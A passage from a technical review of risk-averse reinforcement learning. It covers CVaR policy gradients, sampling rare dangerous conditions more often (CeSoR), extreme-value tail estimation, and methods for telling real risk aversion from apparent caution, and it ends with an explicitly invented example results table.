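Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the change that would make the actions in that episode more likely. The factor Rᵢ − q̂ is negative for every episode whose return is below the VaR, so the update makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to the shortfall.

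Every episode with a return above the VaR has a weight of zero. With α = 0.01 and a batch of 400, the agent learns from at most four episodes. If damage occurs in 0.1% of episodes, 67% of batches contain none, and the agent then learns only from low returns that damage did not cause.

The zero weights also keep the agent from learning good strategies, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". In their guarded maze, the CVaR agent first learned to avoid the guard. By about the 15th batch, it reached the goal by the long, safe path in up to half of its training episodes because its actions were still partly random. None of those episodes fell in the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer that path.

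The gradient also vanishes if all the worst episodes have the same return, because that return is then the VaR and Rᵢ − q̂ is zero for each of them. This happened in the maze after about ten updates, when the worst 5% of most batches were episodes in which the agent met no guard, reached no goal and scored exactly −32.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent rarely escapes from this state. If a share β of its episodes end with the same lowest return, and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

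n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and a batch size of N = 400, the chance of escape is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because the VaR estimate is more accurate. The bound is informative only if β is well above α. At β = 0.07 and N = 400, it gives no useful limit.

Distributional critics don't avoid the problem. In the same maze, a critic-based agent trained for CVaR finished with the same scores as the policy gradient:

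| Method | Mean | 0.05-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional critic, trained for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

Return capping, Luo and Delage's quantile objective, and Muni and colleagues' per-step rewards all let an agent learn from every episode. They waste less data and reduce blindness to success, but they can't provide information about damage that hasn't yet occurred.

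### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

CeSoR, the method that Greenberg and colleagues propose, makes dangerous episodes more common during training. It treats the random conditions of an episode, such as the guard's presence and price, as settings that a separate sampler can change. The agent never observes these settings directly. Each update has four steps:

1. Run 20% of the batch under the original odds and the rest under the sampler's current odds.
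2. Estimate the VaR from the episodes with the original odds.
3. Move the sampler's odds towards the conditions that produced the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy, weighting each episode by its probability under the original odds divided by its probability under the sampler's odds.

The weights keep the averages correct. If the sampler raises the guard's probability from 20% to 60%, episodes with a guard get a weight of 1/3 and episodes without one get a weight of 2. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a sampler that drew exactly from the worst fraction α would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its usual value, which would make up for the data that the CVaR gradient discards.

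Sampling alone doesn't fix blindness to success, so CeSoR also starts with a risk level of 1, which counts every episode, and gradually lowers it to α over the first 80% of training. In the maze, an agent with only the sampler got stuck, as the CVaR policy gradient did. An agent with only the gradual schedule learned the short path past the guard, and an agent with both found the long path.

In the driving game, at α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. It kept a greater distance from the car ahead and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had. In server allocation, also at α = 0.01, its CVaR cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's and 17% lower than the CVaR policy gradient's. The CVaR policy gradient always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more during surges. CeSoR's average cost was only 7% higher than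 the risk-neutral agent's.

These are strong results on tasks with truly rare events, but the method requires knowing the odds and, as Luo and Delage point out, having partial or full control over the environment's randomness. A designer who adds random penalties has that control and can let every method train with altered odds, keeping the original odds for the test. An agent that learns from fixed recordings can't use that control. A designer also can't directly raise the probability of a fall that results from a robot's own movements. The sampler would have to change something that causes falls, such as the wind.

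The sampler can also fail to produce the right kind of episode. In server allocation, it could raise the rate of surges but couldn't limit each episode to exactly one, so it tended to produce either none or several. Training failed with one of the sampler settings that Greenberg and colleagues tried.

Limits on the weights also introduce error. Greenberg and colleagues keep every weight between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. If a sampler raised the probability of damage from 1% to 50%, a damaged episode should get a weight of 0.02, but the limit would raise it to 0.2. Among the resampled episodes, the agent would train as if damage occurred about 9% of the time and could become more cautious than its objective requires.

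Oversampling is just as useful for testing, where it needs no learned sampler. If the fragile policy's broken leg is an independent draw with a known probability of 1%, a researcher can force it in 500 episodes, prevent it in 500 others, and weight the two sets by 1% and 99%. The standard error of the 0.1-CVaR is then about 1.6, compared with 5.6 for 1,000 ordinary episodes, and ordinary testing would need about 12,000 episodes to reach that precision.

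### Estimating the tail from less extreme losses

If nobody can change the odds, another option is to extrapolate. Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ. A shape of 0 gives an exponential tail, a larger ξ gives a heavier one, and the CVaR is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

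Let P be the share of losses above u, and let s = P/α. The CVaR of the loss, where higher is worse, is then approximately

u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 losses exceed the threshold u = 10, and that the excesses have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15. Matching the mean and variance gives ξ = 0.28 and σ = 7.2, and the average of the worst 0.1% of losses comes to about 91. The ordinary estimate would use only the ten largest losses, while the fitted estimate uses all 500. But it is sensitive to the fit, and would fall to about 74 if the standard deviation were 12.

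*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) used this estimate to train policies with a single adjustable parameter. In one experiment, the objective was the average of the worst 0.2% of losses and each update used 2,000 samples, so the ordinary estimate depended on only four of them. Over 50 runs, the extreme-value method approached the best policy faster for all three tail shapes tested, and its advantage grew with heavier tails. The losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which is the ideal case for the method.

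In the second experiment, a financial institution had sold a stock option and had to limit its losses by trading. The extreme-value method again had smaller errors, particularly when each update used 1,000 simulated price paths instead of 10,000. Neither method converged to the best policy, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

The 2024 method estimates a gradient by changing one parameter at a time, which is impractical for a neural network. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) avoids this problem by differentiating the formula directly. A statistical test chooses the threshold at each update, and if no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the method uses the ordinary CVaR estimate instead.

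The first test used a problem whose best parameters are (2, −1). Starting from (4, −3), the method reached about (1.99, −0.99) after 100 updates. Training with the ordinary estimate followed a similar path, so the test confirms that the new gradient works but shows no advantage over the ordinary one.

The main experiment was another hedging problem, in which a neural network chose how much stock to hold on each of 63 days. The simulated stock price jumped in about 2.5% of episodes, and the goal was to minimize the average of the worst 0.1% of losses (the CVaR). Over four training runs, the extreme-value objective improved faster for about 15 rounds and varied less between runs. After about 20 rounds, the two objectives gave similar CVaRs on validation data.

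Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths chosen from the 0.1% with the highest option payoffs:

| Loss | Ordinary paths: usual CVaR training | Ordinary paths: extreme-value training | Extreme paths: usual CVaR training | Extreme paths: extreme-value training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
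| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The reduction on the extreme paths is large, but it isn't a reduction in CVaR, because the test selected paths by the option's payoff and a policy's worst losses may occur on other paths. The similar validation CVaRs suggest that this happened to some extent. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

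The results of the two tests are also hard to reconcile for the policy trained in the usual way. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should be as extreme as the selected ones, and about five of those should produce a loss above 49. Yet the largest loss was only 50.09, and a maximum that low would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such tests. Reporting the CVaR on the ordinary paths, with a confidence interval, would make the comparison much easier to judge.

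It is also unclear whether scarce data explains the advantage. The gap on extreme paths appeared with 50,000 training paths and was still there with 400,000, when the ordinary estimate used 400 tail losses. If scarcity were the main cause, the gap should have narrowed, as it did in the 2024 experiment. The smoother objective may instead have led training to a different policy.

Extrapolation works best when extreme losses are larger versions of common ones, as with market movements. It works less well for traps, whose losses come from a separate mechanism. Suppose ordinary losses are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20, and a trap adds a loss of 1,000 in one episode out of 10,000. A sample of 2,000 episodes misses the trap 82% of the time, and a curve fitted to a sample without the trap would put the average of the worst 0.01% of losses at around 80 to 100, when the true average is about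 1,000.

Fixed penalties are therefore a poor test of extreme-value methods. The guarded maze from 2022 is a better test because its penalties are exponentially distributed, so the amounts by which they exceed any positive threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.

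## Judging whether a method is risk-averse or only looks it

A precise CVaR estimate shows how well a policy performs in its worst episodes, but not why. A robot may have a better CVaR than its competitors because it stands still, because it balances unusually well, or because it gives up speed to avoid a penalty, and only the last of these is risk aversion. Telling these cases apart takes several measures and at least one control experiment.

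### What to report together

Trinh and colleagues test whether risk-aware planners have better lower-tail returns than planners that store only averages. They also measure how often the chosen policies lead to a catastrophe, such as bankruptcy or a fall from the cliff. In tasks whose best value is known, they check whether the error at the start of the search shrinks with more planning.

The answers can conflict. For the third question, Trinh and colleagues define a value gap, the best possible value minus the planner's estimate of it. In the road network, CATSO had the better estimate, but PATSO found the better route. The same conflict appears in the betting game and the guarded maze, where the planner with the smaller gap had the lower CVaR and more catastrophes.

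The published gaps also seem to mix two quantities. In the treasure task, the average-only planners have a gap of 12, the difference between the certain 2 and the CVaR of −10 that their choice produced. Their own estimates would have been near 194, the average of the gamble, making the gap about −192. A benchmark should calculate the gap as the best possible CVaR minus the CVaR that the policy achieves.

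Mean return is the main omission from Trinh and colleagues' full results table. Without it, a reader can't tell what the better tail cost.

| Measure | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|
| Mean return | Rare losses |
| CVaR at the trained α | Whether the agent gave up any average reward, and losses much rarer than α |
| CVaR at other values of α | Which behaviour produced the good or bad tail |
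| Risky-region rate | Whether the agent did anything useful elsewhere |
| Rate of damaging events | The size of each loss and the cost of avoiding it |
| Episode length | Whether the agent spent the time working or standing still |
| Gap to the best CVaR | Why the policy falls short |

CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, so comparing policies at several levels of α, including 1, can help show whether one is risk-averse. If one policy has the higher CVaR at every α, even a risk-neutral agent should prefer it, so its advantage is not evidence of risk aversion. A sign of risk aversion is a crossing, where a policy has a higher CVaR than the alternative at small α but a lower one at α = 1. Adding the risk term to 1R2R produced a crossing in the currency task. RADAC's lead over FQL on the robots is not a crossing, because RADAC also has the higher mean.

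### Other reasons an agent may look cautious

A method can look risk-averse because its agent has not learned to move. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, Fukazawa and colleagues report a mean return of −0.12 and a 0.1-CVaR of −0.11 for CODAC. A motionless robot scores about 0, so this agent apparently did almost nothing, and its returns barely varied. (A CVaR can't exceed the mean of the same episodes, so the two figures must come from slightly different samples or calculations.) Training the same algorithm without the random penalty shows whether it can learn the task.

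A risk-neutral agent can also look very cautious if it is judged only by its risky-region rate. DiffusionQL, which generates its actions with a diffusion model and is trained for a high average return, kept its speed or tilt close to zero in the same tests. Fukazawa and colleagues attribute this to rare, large penalties that lowered its value estimates near the edge of the safe region.

**The robot stays up longer and so collects more reward.** In Hopper and Walker2D, a fall ends the episode. *One Risk to Rule Them All* reports that adding the risk term to 1R2R raised Hopper's average return in high-wind tests on the replay data from about 990 to about 2,320, and raised the CVaR too. If the robot earned about 3 per step in both cases, it stayed up for roughly 330 steps without the term and 770 with it.

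Episode length and reward per step help to explain such a gain. An agent lasts longer if it has traded speed for stability or if it has learned to balance better, but only in the first case does it earn less per step. Episode length also affects the number of violations, since a robot that falls after 20 steps can't spend more than 20 steps beyond its tilt limit. Tables should therefore report violations per step as well as per episode.

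**It avoids unfamiliar actions.** Staying close to the data makes sense for offline methods, especially those that optimise CVaR. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that if two policies differ in a share t of their action choices in a state, their α-CVaRs for any score with range M differ by at most tM/α. With a range of 1,000 and t = 1%, the limit is 10 for the mean and 100 for the 0.1-CVaR. A small departure from the recorded behaviour can therefore lower the CVaR far more than the mean.

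The trouble is that avoiding unfamiliar actions can look just like avoiding danger. 1R2R avoids both, and *One Risk to Rule Them All* gives a formula for the combined effect. Let σ_A be the spread due to chance within each of its models and σ_E the spread due to disagreement between them. If the value V of the next state changes by K for each unit of distance, and both spreads are Gaussian, then

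α-CVaR = V − k · |K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where k is 1.755 for α = 0.1, as before. An action with a chance spread of 5 and no disagreement gets the same deduction as a perfectly predictable action on which the models disagree with a spread of 5.

On the replay data for the ordinary, deterministic version of Hopper, the risk term raised the mean score from about 55 to 93. This environment has almost no chance events to avoid, so most of the gain must have come from the second kind of caution, avoiding actions that the models predicted badly.

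Fukazawa and colleagues count an action as unfamiliar if its distance from the nearest action recorded in similar states is more than three times the median distance. On medium-expert data, RADAC chose such actions about 1% of the time on all three robots, while ORAAC did so 6% to 29% of the time. A low rate shows that an agent stayed near the data. To show risk aversion as well, the agent must avoid dangerous actions more often than an agent that only imitates the same data.

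When the best risk-neutral policy is already cautious, it does well in the tail, and a risk-averse agent has little room to improve on it. In the HIV task, for example, the risk-neutral RAMBO nearly matched 1R2R's CVaR.

### Replacing the random penalty with its average

The designer can separate several of these explanations by training each agent twice, once with the random penalty and once with a fixed penalty equal to its average. In stochastic D4RL's HalfCheetah task, for example, a fixed loss of 7 would replace a 10% chance of losing 70. This removes the risk without changing any policy's mean return. In offline learning, the designer only has to rewrite the recorded rewards.

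If the rest of the task is deterministic, a risk-averse agent should behave like a risk-neutral one once the penalty is fixed. The possible explanations then predict different patterns:

| Reason for caution | Neutral agent, random penalty | Neutral agent, fixed penalty | Risk-averse agent, random penalty | Risk-averse agent, fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | enters | enters | avoids | enters |
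| The risk term discourages unfamiliar actions | enters | enters | avoids | avoids |
| Random penalties spoil the value estimates | avoids | enters | avoids | enters |
| The task or the training favours the safe region anyway | avoids | avoids | avoids | avoids |

An agent that can't move also produces the last pattern, but its mean return is low. If the mean return is reasonably high, the designer has to check whether a better risky policy exists, either by calculation or by training a risk-neutral agent online.

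You can't replace random dynamics with their average without changing each policy's mean return. Replacing a gusting wind with its average, for example, changes how the robot moves and which gaits work.

### Baselines and sweeps

The most useful baseline is the same algorithm without its risk term. For CATSO and PATSO, this means setting α = 1, which makes both plan for average return. Trinh and colleagues instead compare them with three planners from the UCT family, which also explore differently and store less information. Based on the catastrophe counts, risk aversion is a likely explanation for the difference in results, and a run at α = 1 would show how much of the difference it accounts for.

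*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* comes close to a fair comparison on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. It rebuilds every actor-critic method on TD3, a widely used risk-neutral algorithm, and gives all methods the same network architecture. But the three named competitors are all risk-averse, and TD3 itself isn't among them. The new method rarely entered the noisy region over ten training runs, but without a risk-neutral agent for comparison, it's hard to know how often a robot would have entered it without risk aversion.

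A strong risk-neutral baseline from another algorithm family is also useful, because a risk-averse algorithm can learn badly once its risk term is removed. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the risk-averse ORAAC had a CVaR of 743, far above the risk-neutral DiffusionQL's −76 but slightly below the 754 of FQL, which is also risk-neutral. FQL had a higher CVaR than ORAAC on five of the six data sets that Fukazawa and colleagues tested.

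A sweep trains the same algorithm at several risk levels. In theory, the best policy for each α must do at least as well on its own α-CVaR as the policies trained for other levels. The risky-region rate should fall steadily with α in a task with one hazard and one way around it, though it doesn't have to in every environment. If the designer has calculated the α at which the best route changes, as in the mazes with one noisy cell, the agents should switch routes close to that value. Three levels are too few to be convincing, since a risk setting with no effect would still produce the expected order one time in six. With five levels, the chance is 1 in 120.

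*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* varies the risk parameter of the entropic measure on a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and a fall a penalty of 10, and the agent moves in a random direction 20% of the time. Risk-averse agents took a long path away from the cliff, nearly risk-neutral ones behaved like ordinary agents, and risk-seeking ones walked along the edge. At the strongest aversion shown, β = 10 in the notation used earlier (the paper reverses the sign), the learned values grew so large that the agent never reached the goal. If the expected order breaks down at one end of a sweep, the cause may therefore be a numerical failure, which the mean return would reveal.

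The same paper's pendulum experiment adds a risk-seeking agent, a particularly good control for zero-mean noise. The noise starts at the same cart position as in Luo and Delage's version but has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10. The risk-averse agent avoided the noise and the risk-seeking agent sought it out, while both kept a high average return over five training runs. A general preference for one side of the track can't explain both results. An older method, R-AC, had low returns at both the risk-averse and risk-seeking settings and showed no clear response to risk.

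A method's behaviour can also change during training. On the RAMAC bandit, RADAC still placed much of its probability on the dangerous ring after about 200 epochs, and had moved most of it to the safe centre by about 950. It would have looked risk-neutral in an early test. Plotting the risky-region rate over training shows whether the behaviour has settled.

### Fair tuning

Offline learning is meant for situations where trial and error is too dangerous or expensive. Yet *One Risk to Rule Them All* chose the settings for its method, and for most of its competitors, by running the trained policies in the environment. In the currency task, the final evaluation used 10,000 episodes per setting across the five runs. If tuning used the same evaluation, trying 1R2R's six settings took 60,000 episodes. The results show what each method can do with good settings, but not whether someone with only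 the recorded data could find those settings.

The CVaR version of 1R2R also had more settings to choose from, with six against two for ORAAC and one for TD3BC. If six settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the best of them will on average look 1.27 standard errors better than it is. With a standard deviation of 8 between runs and five runs per setting, that is about 4.5 points. A method with one setting has no such bias. Testing the chosen settings in new training runs removes the bias, though a method with more settings still has more chances to find a good one.

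Using one setting for every task is a stricter test. Fukazawa and colleagues did this for the risk weight in RAFMAC, a variant of their method that generates actions by flow matching. They tried six values between 1 and 1,000 and then used 1,000 on all the data sets. A benchmark could be even stricter by choosing settings on some tasks and scoring the method on others.

Methods that apply risk at every step, such as 1R2R, need to be judged separately. *One Risk to Rule Them All* scores 1R2R by static 0.1-CVaR because it is unclear how to evaluate dynamic risk, so it treats the per-step risk level as a hyperparameter and tries 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This is legitimate because the target stays at 0.1, unlike in Trinh and colleagues' tuning.

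A per-step level of 0.9 sounds almost risk-neutral, but it compounds. Suppose that an episode has n independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, and write k(α) for the number of standard deviations by which α-CVaR lies below the mean. Static CVaR deducts k(α) · √n · σ from the total, while dynamic CVaR with per-step level a deducts k(a) · n · σ. The deductions are equal when

n = (k(α) / k(a))²

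By this calculation, a per-step level of 0.5 deducts as much as static 0.1-CVaR at about 5 steps, a level of 0.7 at 12 steps and a level of 0.9 at 81 steps. Over 1,000 steps, even the level of 0.9 deducts 3.5 times as much as static 0.1-CVaR. This may be one reason 0.9, the mildest level available, was the best choice on six of the twelve windy robot data sets.

The tuning runs for 1R2R are already a small sweep. Publishing the mean, CVaR and episode length at each level would require no extra training and would show whether the robots' behaviour changed in the expected order. In small environments with known probabilities, a designer can compute the dynamic value exactly and score each method on the objective it was built for.

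### Bad episodes and bad training runs

A low CVaR can come from one bad training run rather than from the risk a given policy takes, as with the pooled scores on stochastic D4RL.

In the HIV results in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, 1R2R without its risk term averaged a CVaR of 41.2 over five runs, some of which failed, with a standard deviation of 21.9. Four runs at 51.5 and one at 0 would give the same average and nearly the same standard deviation. The four successful runs would then be only 2.4 points below the full method's 53.9.

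Pooling the episodes from all runs would give a very different figure. If one run in five always scores about 0, a fifth of the episodes are failures, and the 0.1-CVaR of the pooled episodes is about 0. The same data would give a CVaR of 0, 41 or 51.5, depending on whether the researcher pools the episodes, averages the runs or leaves out the failed run.

How to calculate CVaR across training runs depends on the claim. Someone who trains an agent once and deploys it without testing risks both a failed training run and bad episodes from a successful one, so CVaR pooled across all runs is appropriate. Someone who can test and discard failed runs needs the CVaR of the successful runs and the share that failed. For comparing algorithms, it is clearest to compute CVaR separately for each run and show every value.

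Average counts can hide the same problem. In the road network, CATSO averaged 3.36 severe highway penalties per 200 test episodes across 50 runs. A policy that crosses one highway in every episode would incur about 80. If two runs learned such a policy and the other 48 had no severe penalties, the average would be 3.2, so the published figure could reflect a few bad runs or a small risk in many.

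Five runs support only rough conclusions. If results are approximately Gaussian across runs, the 95% confidence interval for an algorithm's average extends this far on either side:

| Training runs | Half-width, in standard deviations between runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 |

On Hopper's replay data with moderate wind, 1R2R had a CVaR of 43.9 (standard deviation 11.7) with its risk term and 33.6 (standard deviation 2.8) without it, over five runs. The 95% interval for the difference of 10.3 is about −4 to 25, so these runs don't establish that the term helped.

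A rank test avoids the Gaussian assumption. If all five runs of one method beat all five of another, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. With three runs each, the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% level.

The interquartile mean, a trimmed average that drops the best and worst quarters of the results, is less sensitive to a single odd run than the ordinary mean. In a study of risk, the run it drops may be the one that matters most, so papers should report the number of failed runs alongside the interquartile mean.

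### An invented results table

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long path in 60 steps or cross a patch of ice in 40. The long path returns 85 on average and an undamaged crossing returns 100, both with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. The robot is damaged in 2% of crossings and loses 300. Standing still returns 0, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Crossing the ice has a higher α-CVaR than the long path only when α is above about 0.4.

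All the numbers below are invented. Each learned agent has ten training runs, and the returns are calculated from the known odds of damage, so luck in testing doesn't affect them. Each CVaR is the average of the CVaRs from individual runs. In the fixed-penalty column, a guaranteed loss of 6 per crossing replaces the random damage.

| Agent | Mean | 0.5-CVaR | 0.1-CVaR | Crosses ice (range over runs) | Crosses ice, fixed penalty | Damaged | Steps |
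|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| Long path | 85.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| Ice | 94.0 | 84.1 | 32.6 | 100% | 100% | 2.00% | 40 |
| Risk-neutral baseline | 93.8 | 83.8 | 32.1 | 98% (96–100) | 99% | 1.96% | 40 |
| Method X, α = 1 | 93.6 | 83.5 | 32.0 | 96% (93–99) | 97% | 1.92% | 41 |
| Method X, α = 0.5 | 93.2 | 83.7 | 36.4 | 91% (10–100) | 97% | 1.82% | 42 |
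| Method X, α = 0.1 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 74.1 | 4% (1–8) | 95% | 0.08% | 59 |
| Method Y, α = 1 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 73.0 | 6% (2–11) | 5% | 0.12% | 59 |
| Method Y, α = 0.1 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 74.6 | 3% (0–7) | 4% | 0.06% | 59 |
| Method Z, α = 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0% (0–0) | 0% | 0% | 200 |

The first three rows are fixed policies that serve as reference points. Standing still is perfectly safe but earns nothing. A good risk-neutral agent should have a mean near 94, and a good agent for α = 0.1 should have a CVaR near 76.2.

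The risk-neutral baseline crosses the ice in nearly every episode and has almost the best possible mean return. The task therefore distinguishes the risk-neutral objective from the risk-averse one, and an agent can learn the risky route.

Method X at α = 1 nearly matches the baseline, so X is a competent learner when it ignores risk.

At α = 0.5, X should still cross the ice, because crossing has the higher 0.5-CVaR. Nine of its ten training runs always cross, and the other crosses in only 10% of episodes. The overall crossing rate of 91% therefore reflects one unusual run rather than mild caution in all ten. That run also raises the average of the per-run 0.1-CVaRs to 36.4, whereas pooling all the episodes would give 32.1.

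At α = 0.1, X takes the long path. Its mean return is 8.2 lower than at α = 1, but its 0.1-CVaR is 42.1 higher and 2.1 below the best possible value. X goes back to the ice when the penalty is fixed, so it takes the long path because the penalty is random.

Method Y at α = 1 also avoids the ice, although crossing would raise its mean by 8.5. It still takes the long path when the penalty is fixed instead of random, so something other than risk keeps it there, perhaps a data set with few crossings.

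Method Y at α = 0.1 has the highest 0.1-CVaR of any learned agent and would rank first in a table that reported only 0.1-CVaR. But it behaves almost the same as it does at α = 1, so very little of its score comes from the risk objective.

With Method Z, the robot is never damaged and returns hardly vary. But the mean return of 2.0 and the 200 steps per episode show that the robot barely leaves the start.
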